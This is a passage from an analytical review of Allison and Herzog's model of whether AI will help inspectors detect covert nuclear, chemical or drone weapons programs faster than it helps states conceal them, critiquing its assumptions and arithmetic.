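In the model, early investment can keep detection ahead of concealment for years if concealment improves slowly or moderately. If it improves very fast, better detectors arrive too late to matter much. In that case, Allison and Herzog put more weight on controlling access to AI models and on reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons.

They also tested what happens if states become bolder when concealment is far ahead of detection and make up to four times as many attempts. In the fast scenario, the expected number of undetected attempts rises to 1.44, or 0.90 with heavy investment. Political motives therefore matter as much as technology, though the size of the effect is again an assumption.

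The evidence for the basic attempt rate is thin. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically capable states each have a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret program in a given year, or about 0.05 programs a year in total. As a check, they count the covert programs discovered since 1991. Without the two that began earlier, the count gives about 0.06 a year, close to their assumption. But the count omits undiscovered programs, much as Grimes's data omit secrets that were successfully kept.

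The formula does not support their policy claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. After the crossing, 15 of every 100 attempts would be caught instead of 10, so the number that escape would fall from 90 to 85, or by about 6 percent.

The biggest question is whether AI will improve detection as quickly as it improves concealment. Allison and Herzog expect commercial demand to drive AI forward while bureaucracy, secrecy and small budgets slow the inspectors. This is plausible and fits the IAEA's gradual adoption of AI, but they assume this difference in pace in their model and don't test it. If detection also improved continuously, concealment might overtake it much later or not at all.

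The model is a poor fit for weapons that do not need a scarce material. In the model, detection starts ahead of concealment because nuclear programs need large plants and rare material, but a chemical program inside a working company may be ahead of detection from the first day. The formula then gives about 0.45 undetected attempts over ten years, whatever the growth rate. The pace of AI could still matter, because AI could remove informants and suspicious purchases from a program that was already hard to find.

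The attempt rate would also need to be higher, because many more governments and groups could try to make a chemical weapon or an armed drone than a nuclear bomb. If they made one attempt every two years instead of one every 20, the expected number of undetected attempts would rise tenfold, to about 4.5 over ten years. For these weapons, the number of people who want to try could matter more than the pace of AI.
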